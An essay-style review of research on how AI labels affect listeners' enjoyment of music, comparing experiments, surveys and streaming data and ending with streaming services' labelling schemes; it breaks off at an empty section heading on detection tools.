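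There are enough studies of painting to check this pattern more systematically. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier experiments into one estimate. Across 27 studies, an AI credit had a small negative effect on viewers' emotions and on how much they valued a work. Across 26 studies of knowledge and meaning, the negative effect was moderate. Judging what a picture means draws on beliefs about the person who painted it, and judging the quality of a musical composition presumably draws on similar beliefs about the composer.

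*Moral echoes* contains no question about quality. Most of its measures concern feelings, for which other researchers also found little difference. Its standard errors imply that single ratings had a standard deviation of around 30 points, so the neutral-description gaps are roughly 0.14 standard deviations for liking and for feeling moved, and 0.2 for beauty. Agudo's gaps for emotion were 0.18 and 0.22. The two experiments found similar gaps on similar questions, although they appear in reviews on opposite sides of the question of whether the label matters.

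### How small a penalty could these experiments have missed?

**Sample size** decides whether a gap of that size comes out as a finding or as a null result. Fleckenstein and colleagues planned their comparison to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between the human and AI groups, a figure they took from one of Shank's experiments. With 200 people in each group, the difference between the two averages will miss the true value by about 0.1 standard deviations, simply because of who happens to be in which group:

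√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1

A difference is significant at the usual 5% level when it is about twice its standard error, so the observed gap has to reach roughly 0.2. If the true penalty is 0.3, the observed gap will be that large about 85% of the time.

Now suppose that the true penalty is smaller. In Wu and Holmes's experiment, one of the ratings averaged 3.42 under the human label and 3.23 under the AI label, with a standard deviation of 1.15, so the gap was about 0.17 standard deviations. If the true gap were 0.17, just below the 0.2 threshold, an experiment with two groups of 200 would detect it only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, researchers would report no effect of AI. Fleckenstein's participants each rated three songs, which makes their averages less noisy and raises the chance of detection to slightly over 50%. With one rating each, an 80% chance would have required about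 540 people in each group, or nearly 1,100 in total.

Chia's experiment could detect smaller effects than its sample size suggests because every student rated songs under both credits. If students' average ratings for the two sets of songs correlated at 0.7, 64 students would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations in those averages, roughly the sensitivity Fleckenstein planned for with 400 people. A gap of 0.17 would still be too small to detect reliably, so Chia's null result on liking also does not rule out a small penalty.

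Small samples can't fully explain why the results differ. Fleckenstein and colleagues would almost certainly have detected a fall in liking or beauty as large as the 0.55 standard deviations that Agudo found for quality. Their neutral-description data fit a penalty on liking of at most about a third of a standard deviation. Either listeners judge quality by different standards from liking, or the instrumental piece in Agudo's experiment drew more prejudice than sung pop did in 2025.

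The null results rule out the possibility that an AI label greatly reduces how much people like a pop song, but a small reduction is still quite possible. On Fleckenstein's 100-point scale, a gap of 0.17 standard deviations would be about 5 points. Listeners in the same experiment lowered their ratings by about 7 points when they read that the creator had behaved badly.

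## Why would knowing the origin change what a listener feels?

An AI label doesn't change how a song sounds, so if listeners respond differently after seeing it, the cause must be something they now believe. They may think that nobody meant anything by the music, that it took no work, that a machine has intruded on something only people should do, or that making the song harmed musicians. They may also resent having been fooled. One listener can hold all these beliefs at once, and few experiments have tried to separate them.

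### Music that nobody meant

People often imagine a story, such as a chase or a parting, while listening to music without words. Psychologists call this narrative listening. Wu and Holmes cite evidence that it depends on common ground between composer and listener. Americans, for example, imagine more engaging stories when they hear Western classical music than when they hear Chinese music. A machine may seem even more distant than a composer from another culture, and people credit it with less intention to communicate. Wu and Holmes therefore predicted that listeners would imagine fewer stories if they believed AI had composed a piece.

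In their first study, 99 American adults listened to six one-minute clips after reading that each came from a computer or a human. All six were by human composers, including Mozart, Beethoven and Debussy, but the researchers rendered them with software instruments to make a computer origin plausible. After each clip, participants said whether they had imagined a story and rated how engaging it was. They then rated how much the music seemed to be trying to express something, guessed whether a human or a computer had composed it, and gave their confidence from 0 to 100.

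Wu and Holmes combined the guess and the confidence into a score from −100, for someone certain the composer was a computer, to 100, for someone certain the composer was human. About three-quarters of the participants imagined a story for some clips and not for others. Among them, clips that prompted a story averaged 25 and the rest averaged −17. The stories were also more engaging when people leaned towards a human composer.

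That result has the same weakness as the guesses of Chang and Jing's music students, because a listener who had just pictured a storm at sea may have concluded that only a person could have written the piece.

The second study, the crossed experiment with 300 people, avoided this problem by assigning the labels. Each person heard four clips under each label. The AI label reduced the share of clips that prompted a story from 57% to 50%, or from about 2.3 clips per person to 2.0. It also lowered engagement, which participants rated from 1 to 6.

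The label changed engagement by 0.19 points, much less than the first study might lead us to expect. In that study, each extra point on the belief score was associated with about 0.007 more points of engagement, which adds up to 1.4 points between people certain that a computer composed the music and people certain that a human did. Perhaps many people doubted the label, which the researchers didn't check. Or perhaps much of the link in the first study arose because hearing a good story in the music led people to believe that a human composed it.

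Evidence that listeners find intention lacking in AI music comes from a question about whether the music was trying to express something. Participants gave lower ratings to clips labelled AI. In the first study, once Wu and Holmes took answers to this question into account, people's guesses about the composer no longer predicted whether they imagined a story. You would expect this if believing that a computer made the music matters because it implies that nobody meant anything by it.

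But the researchers measured perceived intention without manipulating it, and did so after asking about the story. A participant who had just written a story about a chase would naturally agree that the music was trying to express something. Ratings of how enjoyable, moving and intense a clip was also predicted whether people imagined a story, so lower perceived intention may be one part of a generally lower opinion of music labelled AI. People also don't need to believe in an author to imagine a story, since they imagined one for half the clips labelled AI. What happened in the stories didn't depend on who they thought had composed the music.

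Other research suggests that listeners look for a mind behind the music. Steinbeis and Koelsch found in 2009 that beliefs about whether a person or a computer composed a piece change activity in brain areas people use to work out what others are thinking. Agudo and colleagues' participants marked down the artist's sensitivity more than anything else when a piece was credited to AI. The researchers suspect that the credit brings to mind a stereotype of machines as unable to feel or convey emotion.

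Hong, Fischer, Ha and Zeng (2022) tested whether 124 people would rate an AI composer's songs higher if it was described as more autonomous. According to He and Sun's summary, this didn't consistently improve ratings. Giving the AI humanlike attributes made people readier to accept it as a musician, and those who accepted it appreciated the music more. Listeners may want someone to relate to more than a composer that makes its own decisions.

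### A threat to human uniqueness

People have long considered composing music distinctively human. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues argue that AI art threatens this view and that people defend the view by belittling the art. In each of their four experiments, with 1,708 participants in total, people saw or heard two works that had the same true origin, but one was credited to a person and the other to AI. They then indicated which work filled them with more awe.

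Only one experiment used music. Its participants, 206 Dutch students, heard two AI-made pieces and reported less awe for the one labelled AI, according to Hedrih (2023), in *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*. The others used paintings and posters. One of these, with 404 people in Britain, also measured how strongly participants believed that creativity is unique to humans. The penalty for the AI label came entirely from people who scored high on this belief. In the last and largest experiment, with 800 people, the penalty was again larger among those who held the belief strongly, and participants were also less likely to want to buy the poster labelled AI.

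A listener who finds both pieces equally pleasant has little besides the label to base a choice on, so this method will detect even a very slight preference for human work and can make it look strong.

The link to a belief in human uniqueness fits the idea of a threat, but it also has a simpler explanation. People who think machines can't be creative will naturally rate a painting as less creative when they hear that a machine made it, whether or not that bothers them. The drop in perceived creativity accounted for the drop in awe, which is as consistent with this inference as with a defensive reaction. Hedrih notes that the study did not establish why people with the belief mark AI art down. The press office at the University of British Columbia, where one of the researchers works, was less cautious and presented the threat as the cause in its UBC News headline, *People dislike AI art because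 it threatens their humanity* (2023).

Physiological measurements could show whether listeners are calmly drawing an inference or reacting defensively, and Dunham, van Kleef and Stamkou (2025) took some. They ran two experiments, with 50 and 372 people, in which only the music's stated origin varied. According to He and Sun, people who believed that AI had made the music appreciated it less, reported weaker emotion, and showed less activity in the parasympathetic nervous system, which calms the body, for example by slowing the heart. The effects were stronger in people who thought of creativity as uniquely human, so here the pattern from paintings extends to music.

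Dunham and colleagues interpret the fall in parasympathetic activity as a sign of threat. This is the best evidence for the threat explanation, but parasympathetic activity also falls when people concentrate, and a listener who has just learned that AI made a piece may listen harder for flaws. He and Sun warn against generalising from these pieces and listeners to all AI music.

If people are defending themselves, the penalty should be largest for the best AI music, because a clumsy song isn't threatening. In the Myndstream experiment, a correct label reduced liking far more for the calm AI piece, which people liked most without labels, than for the less popular upbeat one. However, most listeners had also thought the calm piece was made by a human, so more of them learned something new from its label.

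Santoro and Monin (2023), whom Wu and Holmes cite, found that after learning about advances in AI, people rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. When a listening experiment opens with a passage about AI's impressive abilities, as Wu and Holmes's first study did, the passage itself may therefore make participants value human creativity more than they would in everyday listening.

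### Effort and expectation

People tend to value things more when they know more work went into them. A song that someone made in a few seconds by typing a prompt might therefore seem worth less than the same song made over weeks in a studio. This would explain why people in Deezer's survey objected less to using AI for mixing than for making a whole track, since a musician who only mixes with AI has still done the rest of the work.

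The evidence for this explanation in music is thin. Shank and colleagues asked participants about effort, but no study in He and Sun's table varied how much work a song took while keeping its maker the same. Some findings also fit the explanation poorly. Trained musicians know best how many hours of practice a piano performance takes, yet in Ansani's experiment they marked down the self-playing piano no more than other listeners did. In Raj and colleagues' study, readers gave a person working with AI no more credit for a story than they gave AI alone, although they may have pictured someone typing a single prompt.

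Researchers could easily test whether effort explains the difference by crediting one recording to a songwriter who improvised it in ten minutes, a songwriter who worked on it for a month, a Suno user who accepted the first result, and a Suno user who spent a month rejecting and rewriting. If effort matters most, listeners should respond more favorably when the credit goes to the Suno user who spent a month on it than when it goes to the improviser.

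Expectations could work in two opposite ways. They can make music seem closer to what the listener expected, as when Ansani's viewers described differences in rhythm and dynamics between two identical soundtracks. They can also serve as a standard of comparison, so that a decent song sounds better to someone who expected a bad one. This second process may explain why Edelblum and Poe's listeners warmed to AI songs as they heard them.

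Hong, Peng and Williams (2021) tested expectations directly by giving 299 people AI-composed classical or dance music, along with positive or negative information that confirmed or violated what people expect of AI. According to He and Sun, the effect of this information depended on the genre and on whether the information was positive or negative. Each of the eight combinations had only about 37 people, unless participants took part in more than one. The steadier finding was that people who accepted that AI can be creative rated the music higher, which is as much evidence about attitudes as about surprise.

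Shank and colleagues also use expectations to explain why their results differed between classical and electronic music, but they never measured how much the AI credit surprised people. The idea is also hard to refute if a pleasant surprise can explain any rise in ratings and an unpleasant one any fall. To test it, researchers would have to record what each person expects before the music starts and use that to predict whether their ratings will rise or fall.

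### Attachment to an artist

Many listeners feel that they know a singer they have never met, a one-sided attachment that psychologists call a parasocial relationship. If this attachment is part of a song's appeal, learning that the singer doesn't exist leaves the listener with no one to be attached to. For Horder's mother-in-law, who wanted tickets to see an AI singer, no change in the sound could make up for that.

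Douros, Kasaras and Milioris (2026), in *When Algorithms Create Culture*, surveyed 466 people aged 17 to 28 about their willingness to listen to AI music and recommend it. Those who felt more attached to AI artists were more willing, even after the researchers adjusted for enjoyment, the opinions of friends and many other factors. The link was modest. After these adjustments, a difference of one standard deviation in attachment corresponded to a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations in willingness. Willingness could also lead to attachment, since people who already enjoy AI music are the most likely to grow fond of its artists.

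The survey shows that people, at least young people, can become attached to an artificial performer. Douros and colleagues cite research in which being open about a character's artificial origin didn't necessarily weaken the attachment, provided the character had an emotional story. This counts against the idea that listeners can only become attached to a real person. It doesn't show what happens when people become attached to a performer they believe is real and then learn otherwise.

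Experiments on labels can hardly test this explanation, because participants hear unfamiliar songs by unknown artists and have no attachment to lose. Fleckenstein and colleagues asked listeners how connected they felt to the music. When the creator was described neutrally, listeners felt 2.3 points less connected on a 100-point scale if the creator was an AI, while their beauty ratings were 5.7 points lower. If the missing relationship caused the penalty, connection ratings should have dropped more than beauty ratings. Reading that a human musician had bullied young artists lowered connection by 7.3 points, so people may find it easier to connect with music from a neutral machine than from a nasty person. However, the AI figures have wide margins of error, and hearing one three-minute song is very different from being a fan for years.

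### Harm to musicians

A listener may like an AI song and still object to it because developers trained the model on musicians' recordings without permission, or because the song takes work from professional musicians. Under this explanation, the AI label lowers ratings by reminding listeners of these objections.

The survey by Douros and colleagues seems to be evidence against an ethical explanation. Participants expressed strong ethical worries about AI music, but neither these nor the fear that musicians would lose their jobs predicted willingness to listen once the model included the other factors. The researchers conclude that young people's acceptance depends more on enjoyment and relationships than on ethics.

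Their analysis doesn't quite establish this. Someone with a moral objection probably expects to enjoy AI music less, and the effect of that objection would then appear in the model as an effect of enjoyment. "Innovation resistance" did lower willingness, and the researchers describe it as covering principled resistance to innovations that threaten established values, so it may include some of the moral objection. At least half the participants were also on the unwilling side of the scale. Participants answered questions about AI music in general, without hearing any.

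Fleckenstein and colleagues found that listeners liked a song less when they were told its creator had behaved badly, whether the creator was a person or an AI model. Good behaviour didn't raise ratings for either. If the same holds for training data, telling listeners that a model learned from stolen recordings would lower their ratings of its songs, but telling them that the musicians had consented wouldn't raise them.

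But the harm in their descriptions was cruelty towards vulnerable people. The researchers point out that plagiarism, a breach of fairness, might have a different effect. They also can't rule out that reading any unpleasant paragraph makes the next three minutes less enjoyable, whether or not it concerns morality. If participants blamed the people who built the AI, that wouldn't be a flaw in a test of moral objection, since musicians blame them too.

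A plain AI label gives no information about training data or lost jobs, so it can trigger a moral objection only in listeners who already know about these disputes and think of them when they see the label. Researchers could test this cleanly by describing the same AI song as the product of a model trained either on licensed music or on recordings taken without permission. None of the 18 studies in He and Sun's review did this.

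### Disliking AI or resenting the deception

The listeners in the popular claim differ from most participants in label experiments because they were mistaken about a song's origin for a while. When Kamyla Gooden turned against "I Run", she may have been rejecting AI music or resenting that she had been misled. Her press quote is consistent with either explanation.

Real cases suggest how the two could come apart:

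| | A person sang it | AI sang it |
|---|---|---|
| **Public from the start** | "I Run" with Kaitlin Aragon's vocal | Xania Monet |
| **Came out later** | Milli Vanilli | The Velvet Sundown |

Deception may matter a good deal to listeners. Milli Vanilli's downfall involved deception but no AI, and Monet's songs charted although their use of AI was public from the start. But the songs, years and audiences differ too much for a reliable comparison.

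An experimenter could fill all four cells with a single recording by changing only what listeners learn about the voice and when. The difference between the rows in the left column would measure resentment at deception alone, and the difference between the columns in the top row would measure dislike of AI alone. If the bottom right cell scored lower than those two differences together predict, that would mean listeners mind AI more when someone has hidden it.

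None of the 18 studies that He and Sun review isolates deception in this way. Most experimenters name the creator before the music starts, so participants never feel misled. Edelblum and Poe gave the source before the song in some cases and after it in others, but He and Sun report that resistance weakened with listening, which doesn't show whether the people told afterwards felt tricked.

Agudo's second experiment comes closest to separating the effect of being misled from the effect of AI. Both groups learned at the end that they had been wrong about the artist, but only those who had believed an AI artist was human thought less of the artist afterwards. Being misled therefore doesn't lower ratings by itself, which is some evidence that listeners were reacting to the AI. However, the researchers had misled them, so they had no reason to blame the artist. The result may not apply to a more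 personal deception, such as inventing four band members with photographs and biographies.

In many experiments that use false credits, the researchers tell participants the truth at the end. Asking for one more rating at that point would take almost no extra effort and would show how people respond to a song after a correction. Fleckenstein's team told 400 people the truth and let them withdraw their answers. Nobody withdrew, but the participants did not rate the songs again.

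### Two routes from a song to a response

He and Sun propose that music affects people by two routes, and that beliefs about where a song came from act on only one of them. The other route starts from the sound. A fast tempo, a minor key, a rising volume or a harsh timbre quickly produces a feeling, draws attention and changes the heart rate, and can do so without the listener thinking about who made the music.

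What a listener knows or assumes about a song's source affects their judgements about whether someone meant the music, worked at it, lived through what it describes or had any creativity to draw on. Those judgements then affect how good, authentic and expressive the song seems. An AI label changes the listener's beliefs about the source without changing the sound.

AI-generated music seems to evoke at least simple emotions through its sound. Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025) showed 88 people videos with human-made and AI-made soundtracks. Viewers' pupils widened more with the AI soundtracks, but the pleasantness of their feelings didn't differ. The soundtracks were different pieces, so this isn't evidence that AI music is more stirring in general. Qi, Song and Yu (2026) collected responses from 283 people to 16 human pieces and 16 made with Suno, each meant to convey a strong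 emotion. Listeners recognised ecstasy, rage and terror better in the human pieces, and grief about equally well in both.

If He and Sun are right, an AI label should lower judgements of quality more than it lowers immediate feelings. Agudo, Ansani and Shank mostly found this pattern with identical recordings. The same idea explains why some listeners enjoy an AI song but don't want to share it.

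Some results fit this account less well, because listeners' beliefs about a song's origin also affected feelings that were supposed to come from the sound. Dunham's listeners reported weaker emotion when they believed a song was made by AI, and their bodies reacted differently too. Wu and Holmes found that the AI label lowered ratings of how moving and intense a clip was. MIT Media Lab's *What listeners feel vs what they say* reports that listeners in the Myndstream experiment were often more moved when they believed a person had composed the track, even when they were wrong.

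He and Sun allow for this by letting the two routes influence each other. That is probably realistic, but it makes the proposal harder to refute, because it is consistent with the results whether or not a label changes feelings. Most of the evidence on feelings also consists of ratings that people give after the music stops, when they have had time to reason about the source. To see whether beliefs interfere from the start, researchers would have to track feelings second by second while the same recording plays under different labels.

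The proposal also groups intention, effort, authenticity and creativity into one route without establishing which of them produces the label's effect. It is therefore better at identifying where the effect arises than at explaining why.

Listeners who come across an unlabelled song already have beliefs about its source, usually that the singer is a person. Learning that the song is AI-generated replaces that belief with a less flattering one, and how much appeal the song loses depends on how much the original belief had added.

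Researchers don't know how the two routes affect a listener's response to a song over months. Studies have almost always played short, unfamiliar excerpts once, and He and Sun found no firm evidence on lasting attachment, personal meaning or memories associated with AI music. Someone who played a Velvet Sundown track every evening through a bad summer is more attached to it than any participant in these experiments was to an excerpt. Those memories might preserve the listener's feelings for the song after they learn its origin, or the discovery might spoil both the song and the memories.

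## Do listeners act on the dislike they express?

Surveys find widespread dislike of AI songs, but most experiments that label songs as AI-generated find a small penalty or none. Listeners who acted on this dislike would skip the songs, refuse to pay for them and filter them out where a service allowed it. Researchers know much less about what people do than about what they say, and the most careful tests with real money have used stories, games and pictures instead of songs.

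### A net score of −20%

Luminate, a US company that collects data on entertainment audiences, first asked about generative AI in its quarterly consumer survey in May 2025. According to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, net interest in music made with AI fell from −13% that month to −20% in November. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) dates the −20% result to September. It reflects the 44% of Americans who would be less interested in music if AI were involved, minus the 24% who would be more interested.

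A net figure is the positive share minus the negative share, here 24 − 44 = −20. It doesn't mean that 20% of people dislike AI music, and it doesn't show how many are indifferent. A country split 60 to 40 against AI music would score −20, and so would one where 20% disliked it and everyone else was indifferent. In Luminate's survey, about a third of people were indifferent.

The seven-point fall in the net score may also involve fewer people than it seems to. Someone who switches from "more interested" to "less interested" counts twice, because they leave the positive share and join the negative one. If the whole fall came from such switches, 3.5% of Americans would have changed sides. The youngest groups, Gen Z and Gen Alpha, moved furthest. Their net score dropped by ten points, as their "less interested" share rose by six and their "more interested" share fell by four.

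Luminate didn't ask people why they felt that way. Audrey Schomer, who wrote its report, suggested to Michigan Public that musicians' campaigns against AI had influenced their fans, and that young people worry about AI taking entry-level jobs. The Velvet Sundown was also exposed between the two waves. Wendel's newer survey suggests that American opinion has kept getting worse. In 2026, 37% of Americans called AI a valuable tool for making music, down 17 points in a year. Over the same year, the share of people using AI at least weekly rose 13 points to 49% across the eight countries surveyed.

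Luminate asked about interest, and a person who is "less interested" in AI music can still let it play. The answers for film and television (43% less interested, 24% more) were almost identical to those for music, so many respondents were probably giving their view of AI in entertainment generally, not recalling songs they had heard. Respondents were especially negative about new songs that imitate an existing artist, yet "I Run" drew millions of plays while listeners believed its singer was Jorja Smith.

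### Paying for a story they had marked down

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared readers' opinions of a story with what they would give up for it. They had GPT-4 write a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, in the style of the author Jason Brown, and recruited 654 Americans to read it. Everyone first read a short biography of Brown. Half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story, while the other half still believed it was his.

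The researchers interrupted the story halfway. They asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, the reader would spend typing out text to see it. After each reader had named a maximum, the researchers drew an amount at random. If it was no higher than the maximum, the reader gave up that amount and saw the ending. Otherwise the reader gave up nothing and didn't see it. This was meant to encourage honest answers, because readers who named too low a maximum risked missing an ending they wanted, and those who named too high a maximum risked giving up more than it was worth to them.

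Readers who knew about ChatGPT's role rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower on an index of qualities such as authenticity and atmosphere. But both groups bid about 18 cents and offered about 2.4 minutes of work on average, with differences of only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Those who knew spent about 2% less time reading, a difference that could easily be chance.

In Abel and Johnson's *Would you read a story written by a machine?* (2025), 36.6% of participants said afterwards that they would have paid more for human writing, and 1.5% said the same of AI writing. Those who said they valued human writing rated the story half a standard deviation lower when they knew AI had written it, and spent slightly less time on it. But they bid about the same whether the story was credited to a human or to AI. Abel and Johnson conclude that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where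 their beliefs are".

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, partly because the expected drop in bids was small. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher bid 4.8 cents more on average. If the label's effect on ratings carried over to bids at that rate, it would lower them by 0.28 × 4.8, or about 1.3 cents. If bids had a standard deviation of 15 cents, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 50, an experiment with 654 people would have only about a one in five chance of detecting that drop. Abel and Johnson can rule out a fall of more than 0.18 standard deviations, which on the same assumption is nearly 3 cents, or 15% of the average bid. That barely excludes the low end of the 15–25% gap that Edelblum and Poe found in willingness to endorse AI songs.

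Another problem is that bidding more for a story by Jason Brown did not help him, because the researchers took the money out of a bonus. Yet of the participants who said they would pay more for human writing, 64% gave concern for writers' livelihoods as a reason. A fan who buys a record, by contrast, can support the singer.

Readers also made their bids halfway through the story, when they wanted to know how it ended. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that people might decide differently about starting a story labelled as AI, and that they might pay extra for human work when others can see them. The story was about a professor's troubles with AI, which may also have made ChatGPT's authorship more intriguing than it would be for a love story.

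People's bids didn't follow their opinions in *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026) either. In that experiment, 117 people rated answers from four unnamed AI models and bid for access by the same random-price method. Participants had consistent style preferences, but those who found a model's writing more attractive didn't bid detectably more for it. They were bidding for a tool rather than a song, though, and 117 people are too few to rule out a modest link between attractiveness and bids.

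*Creative destruction* (2026) tests the effect of human involvement more directly. People and an AI designed games for the same experimental market, and the researchers varied what consumers learned about human involvement in making them. This information didn't change what consumers would pay, and they still preferred the AI's games when they knew that no human had helped make them. Their indifference to human involvement may not extend to music, because a player can judge a game by whether it is fun, while many listeners think of a song as a person expressing something.

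Timo Heinrich, Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker have designed an auction that addresses some weaknesses in Abel and Johnson's test. Their plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), uses mugs with haiku on them and prints of pictures, some by people and others by AI. The researchers screen the items beforehand and keep only those whose origin people can't reliably guess. Each participant gets £12 and bids in ten auctions against three others, knowing whether the items are human-made or AI-made. In the one auction that counts for real, the highest bidder wins the item but pays the second-highest bid, so it again makes sense to bid what the item is worth to you.

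Other people can see a print on the wall or a mug on a desk, so these bids could reflect a reluctance to be seen with AI work that wouldn't show up in private reading. Heinrich and colleagues predicted lower bids for the AI items in both categories. With 252 people under each label, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.25 standard deviations. Their design builds on the 2025 paper *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*.

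### Half the uploads and a sliver of the listening

What people play on a streaming service is a better guide to their behaviour than what they would bid. Press coverage often starts from the number of AI tracks that arrive each day, which has grown quickly on Deezer. The April 2025 figure comes from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the November 2025 figure from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, the April 2026 figure from MusicRadar's *Daily deliveries keep increasing*, and the June 2026 figure from Deezer itself. The last column is calculated from the other two.

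| | AI tracks a day | Share of new uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | just over 50% at peak | about 90,000 |

The number of AI tracks more than quadrupled while the number of other tracks hardly changed. This suggests that AI songs are adding to the usual supply rather than replacing it, though the figures are rounded and Deezer's detection tool may have improved over the period.

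Streaming grew too, from a much lower base. AI tracks had about 0.5% of Deezer's streams in November 2025 and have between 1% and 3% now. Bots and other manipulation accounted for up to 70% of these streams in the November estimate and up to 85% in Deezer's later estimate for all of 2025, compared with 8% across the entire catalogue. Without the fraudulent streams, AI tracks had at least 0.15% of streams in November 2025 and have between 0.15% and 0.45% now. People's real listening to AI songs on Deezer may have tripled or hardly grown.

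Upload counts are a poor measure of demand because uploading costs almost nothing. Someone who uses bots to collect royalties needs many tracks to spread the plays across, whether or not anyone likes them. Deezer announced in July that it would delete AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months, which suggests that most of them had no listeners. The market for phone apps looks similar. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher named Zhang estimated that AI coding agents had raised the number of new apps by about 160% by April 2026, while the number of apps with more than ten reviews dropped.

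Comparing the share of uploads with the share of streams also exaggerates how unpopular AI songs are, because new uploads compete with all the music ever recorded. Suppose that songs uploaded in the past year get a tenth of all streams. If half of those songs were AI-generated and as popular as the rest, they would get only 5% of streams. The real share is far below that, but Deezer doesn't recommend AI tracks, so their low share doesn't establish whether people would reject AI songs if a service recommended them.

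People who come to Deezer from other services have had more chance to come across AI songs, and 57% of them bring at least one in their playlists. This is consistent with AI songs making up a fraction of 1% of streams. If one in every 350 saved tracks were AI-generated, and these were scattered at random, about 57% of people with 300 saved tracks would have at least one. One in 350 is 0.29%, in the middle of the range for real listening on Deezer.

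### Clothes, chicken nuggets and songs

MIDiA Research's *The Chicken Nugget Theory of AI music consumption* (2026) suggests that attitudes and behaviour differ because people judge what they consume by the result, however much they dislike the process. The chef Jamie Oliver once showed a group of children the scraps and additives that go into chicken nuggets. The children were disgusted, but all of them still wanted to eat the nuggets. The article makes the same point about clothes, since most people would say they prefer an artisan's work but most wear machine-made clothes.

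A person can sincerely prefer handmade clothes and still buy factory-made ones, because handmade clothes cost far more. A streaming subscriber pays the same for AI songs and human ones and has millions of human songs to choose from, so even a listener with a mild objection to AI could avoid it without paying more. If people who know which songs are AI-generated keep playing them, that is stronger evidence of indifference than buying factory-made clothes.

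For most listeners, the main obstacle to avoiding AI-generated music is finding out which songs are AI-generated. Someone who wrongly believes that their playlists contain none has no reason to change what they play, so their plays of an unlabelled AI song don't show that they have no objection to AI.

Deezer is about to make AI-generated music easier to avoid. Wendel announced in October that users would get a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from their search results. In the 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out such music, down from 45% a year earlier. The share of users who turn on the switch will allow one of the first direct comparisons between what listeners say they want and what they do. That share will probably be much lower than 41%, because users have to find the switch and many never change their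 settings. For a fair comparison, Deezer would have to show the switch to a random sample of users and count how many use it.

### Plays before and after a label

When the press exposes an act as AI-generated, people who had been listening without knowing learn the origin, but a later fall in streams doesn't by itself show that they left because of it. Suppose the act's weekly plays fall from 1 million to 400,000 in the two months after the news. Some listeners may have turned away because of the AI, but sudden hits usually fade whoever made them, and people who came out of curiosity soon leave. A study that selects acts because their plays spiked is almost certain to find a decline.

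To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare the AI act with human artists in the same genre who had a similar spike and a similar burst of press for another reason, such as a lawsuit or a viral video. If those artists' plays fell from 1 million to 500,000 over the same two months, most of the AI act's decline would have happened anyway. Disclosure could account for at most the remaining 100,000 plays, a fifth of the 500,000 the act could otherwise have expected. Following only the accounts that played the songs before the news came out would also help, because people who arrive afterwards out of curiosity distort the totals in both directions.

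A marketplace for images comes closer to such a test. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Samuel Goldberg and others on a site that sold only human-made images until December 2022, when it began accepting AI-generated ones if they were labeled. The researchers studied more than 3.2 million images from 62,000 producers and found that sales rose after the change, so buyers evidently didn't shun the AI images. But every AI image was labeled from the start, so the sales can't show how many more people would have bought the same images without a label. These buyers also mostly need a picture for a practical use, such as an advertisement, and have little reason to care who made it.

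Deezer has labelled AI albums since June 2025, so it has records of how often people played songs before and after it labelled them. A simple comparison of those plays would not isolate the effect of the label, because Deezer also removes AI tracks from its recommendations, which reduces plays with or without a label.

A streaming company could settle whether listeners act on their dislike by running an experiment. It would label AI songs for a random half of its users first and for the other half a couple of months later, keeping the recommendations and songs the same for both. It would then compare how often each half skips an AI song, finishes it, saves it, plays it again within a month and sends it to a friend, leaving out accounts that look like bots. The delayed half would lose nothing permanently, since most services did not label AI songs before.

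Such an experiment could detect effects much smaller than those in any listening test. If 60% of people finish an AI song without the label and 58% finish it with it, the company would need about 9,600 listeners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A service with millions of users would pass that number within hours. It could also test whether people who said in a survey that they dislike AI music skip more when the label appears than people who said they don't mind. If both groups skip equally often, people don't act on the dislike they report. If the first group skips much more, the survey answers are a reasonable guide to behaviour, and low demand for labelled songs would reflect what those listeners want.

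## Who has to say that a song is AI-generated, and how do they say it?

A company that wants to label AI-generated songs first has to identify them. Deezer analyses the audio. Apple asks the record labels and distributors that deliver the music. Spotify asks them too, and its staff also judge whether an artist profile shows a real person. Each method misses songs that another would catch, so the same recording can be labelled on one service but not on another.

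| Label | Who supplies the information | What triggers it | Where listeners see it | What else follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's AI tag | Deezer's detection tool | The audio looks fully AI-generated | On the album page | No place in recommendations or editorial playlists |
| Apple's Transparency Tags | Record label or distributor | AI made a "material portion" of the content | "Made With AI" label, promised for late 2026 | Nothing announced |
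| Spotify's AI Credits | Artist, through a label or distributor | The artist reports using AI | In the song's credits | Nothing announced |
| Spotify's AI Persona badge | Artist or Spotify's reviewers | The public identity looks like a realistic AI-generated person | On the profile, in search and beside tracks in playlists | No recommendations by default |
| Verified by Spotify | Spotify | Signs of a real, active artist | On the profile and in search | Nothing announced |

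### Deezer's tag

Deezer checks the music that distributors deliver and tags songs its tool identifies as AI-generated, without needing anyone's cooperation. Wendel reports that Deezer had tagged more than 14 million albums by October 2026 and had kept 42 million tracks out of its recommendations by August. A tagged song can still earn royalties, because Deezer withholds money only for streams it judges fraudulent. The company has said that cutting off payment for AI music altogether would need careful thought.

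The tag covers only fully AI-generated music, but 80% of people in Wendel's 2026 survey wanted labels on AI-assisted music as well. In France, slightly more people wanted a label on AI-assisted music (90%) than on fully generated music (88%), perhaps because they think listeners are less likely to notice the AI's contribution.

In June 2026, Deezer (2026) released a free online detector that also lets people who use other services check their playlists for AI tracks. It works with playlists from 20 platforms. Deezer reported then that 43% of people who switched to its service had AI tracks in their playlists, and that share had risen to 57% by October.

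### How a detection tool works and fails

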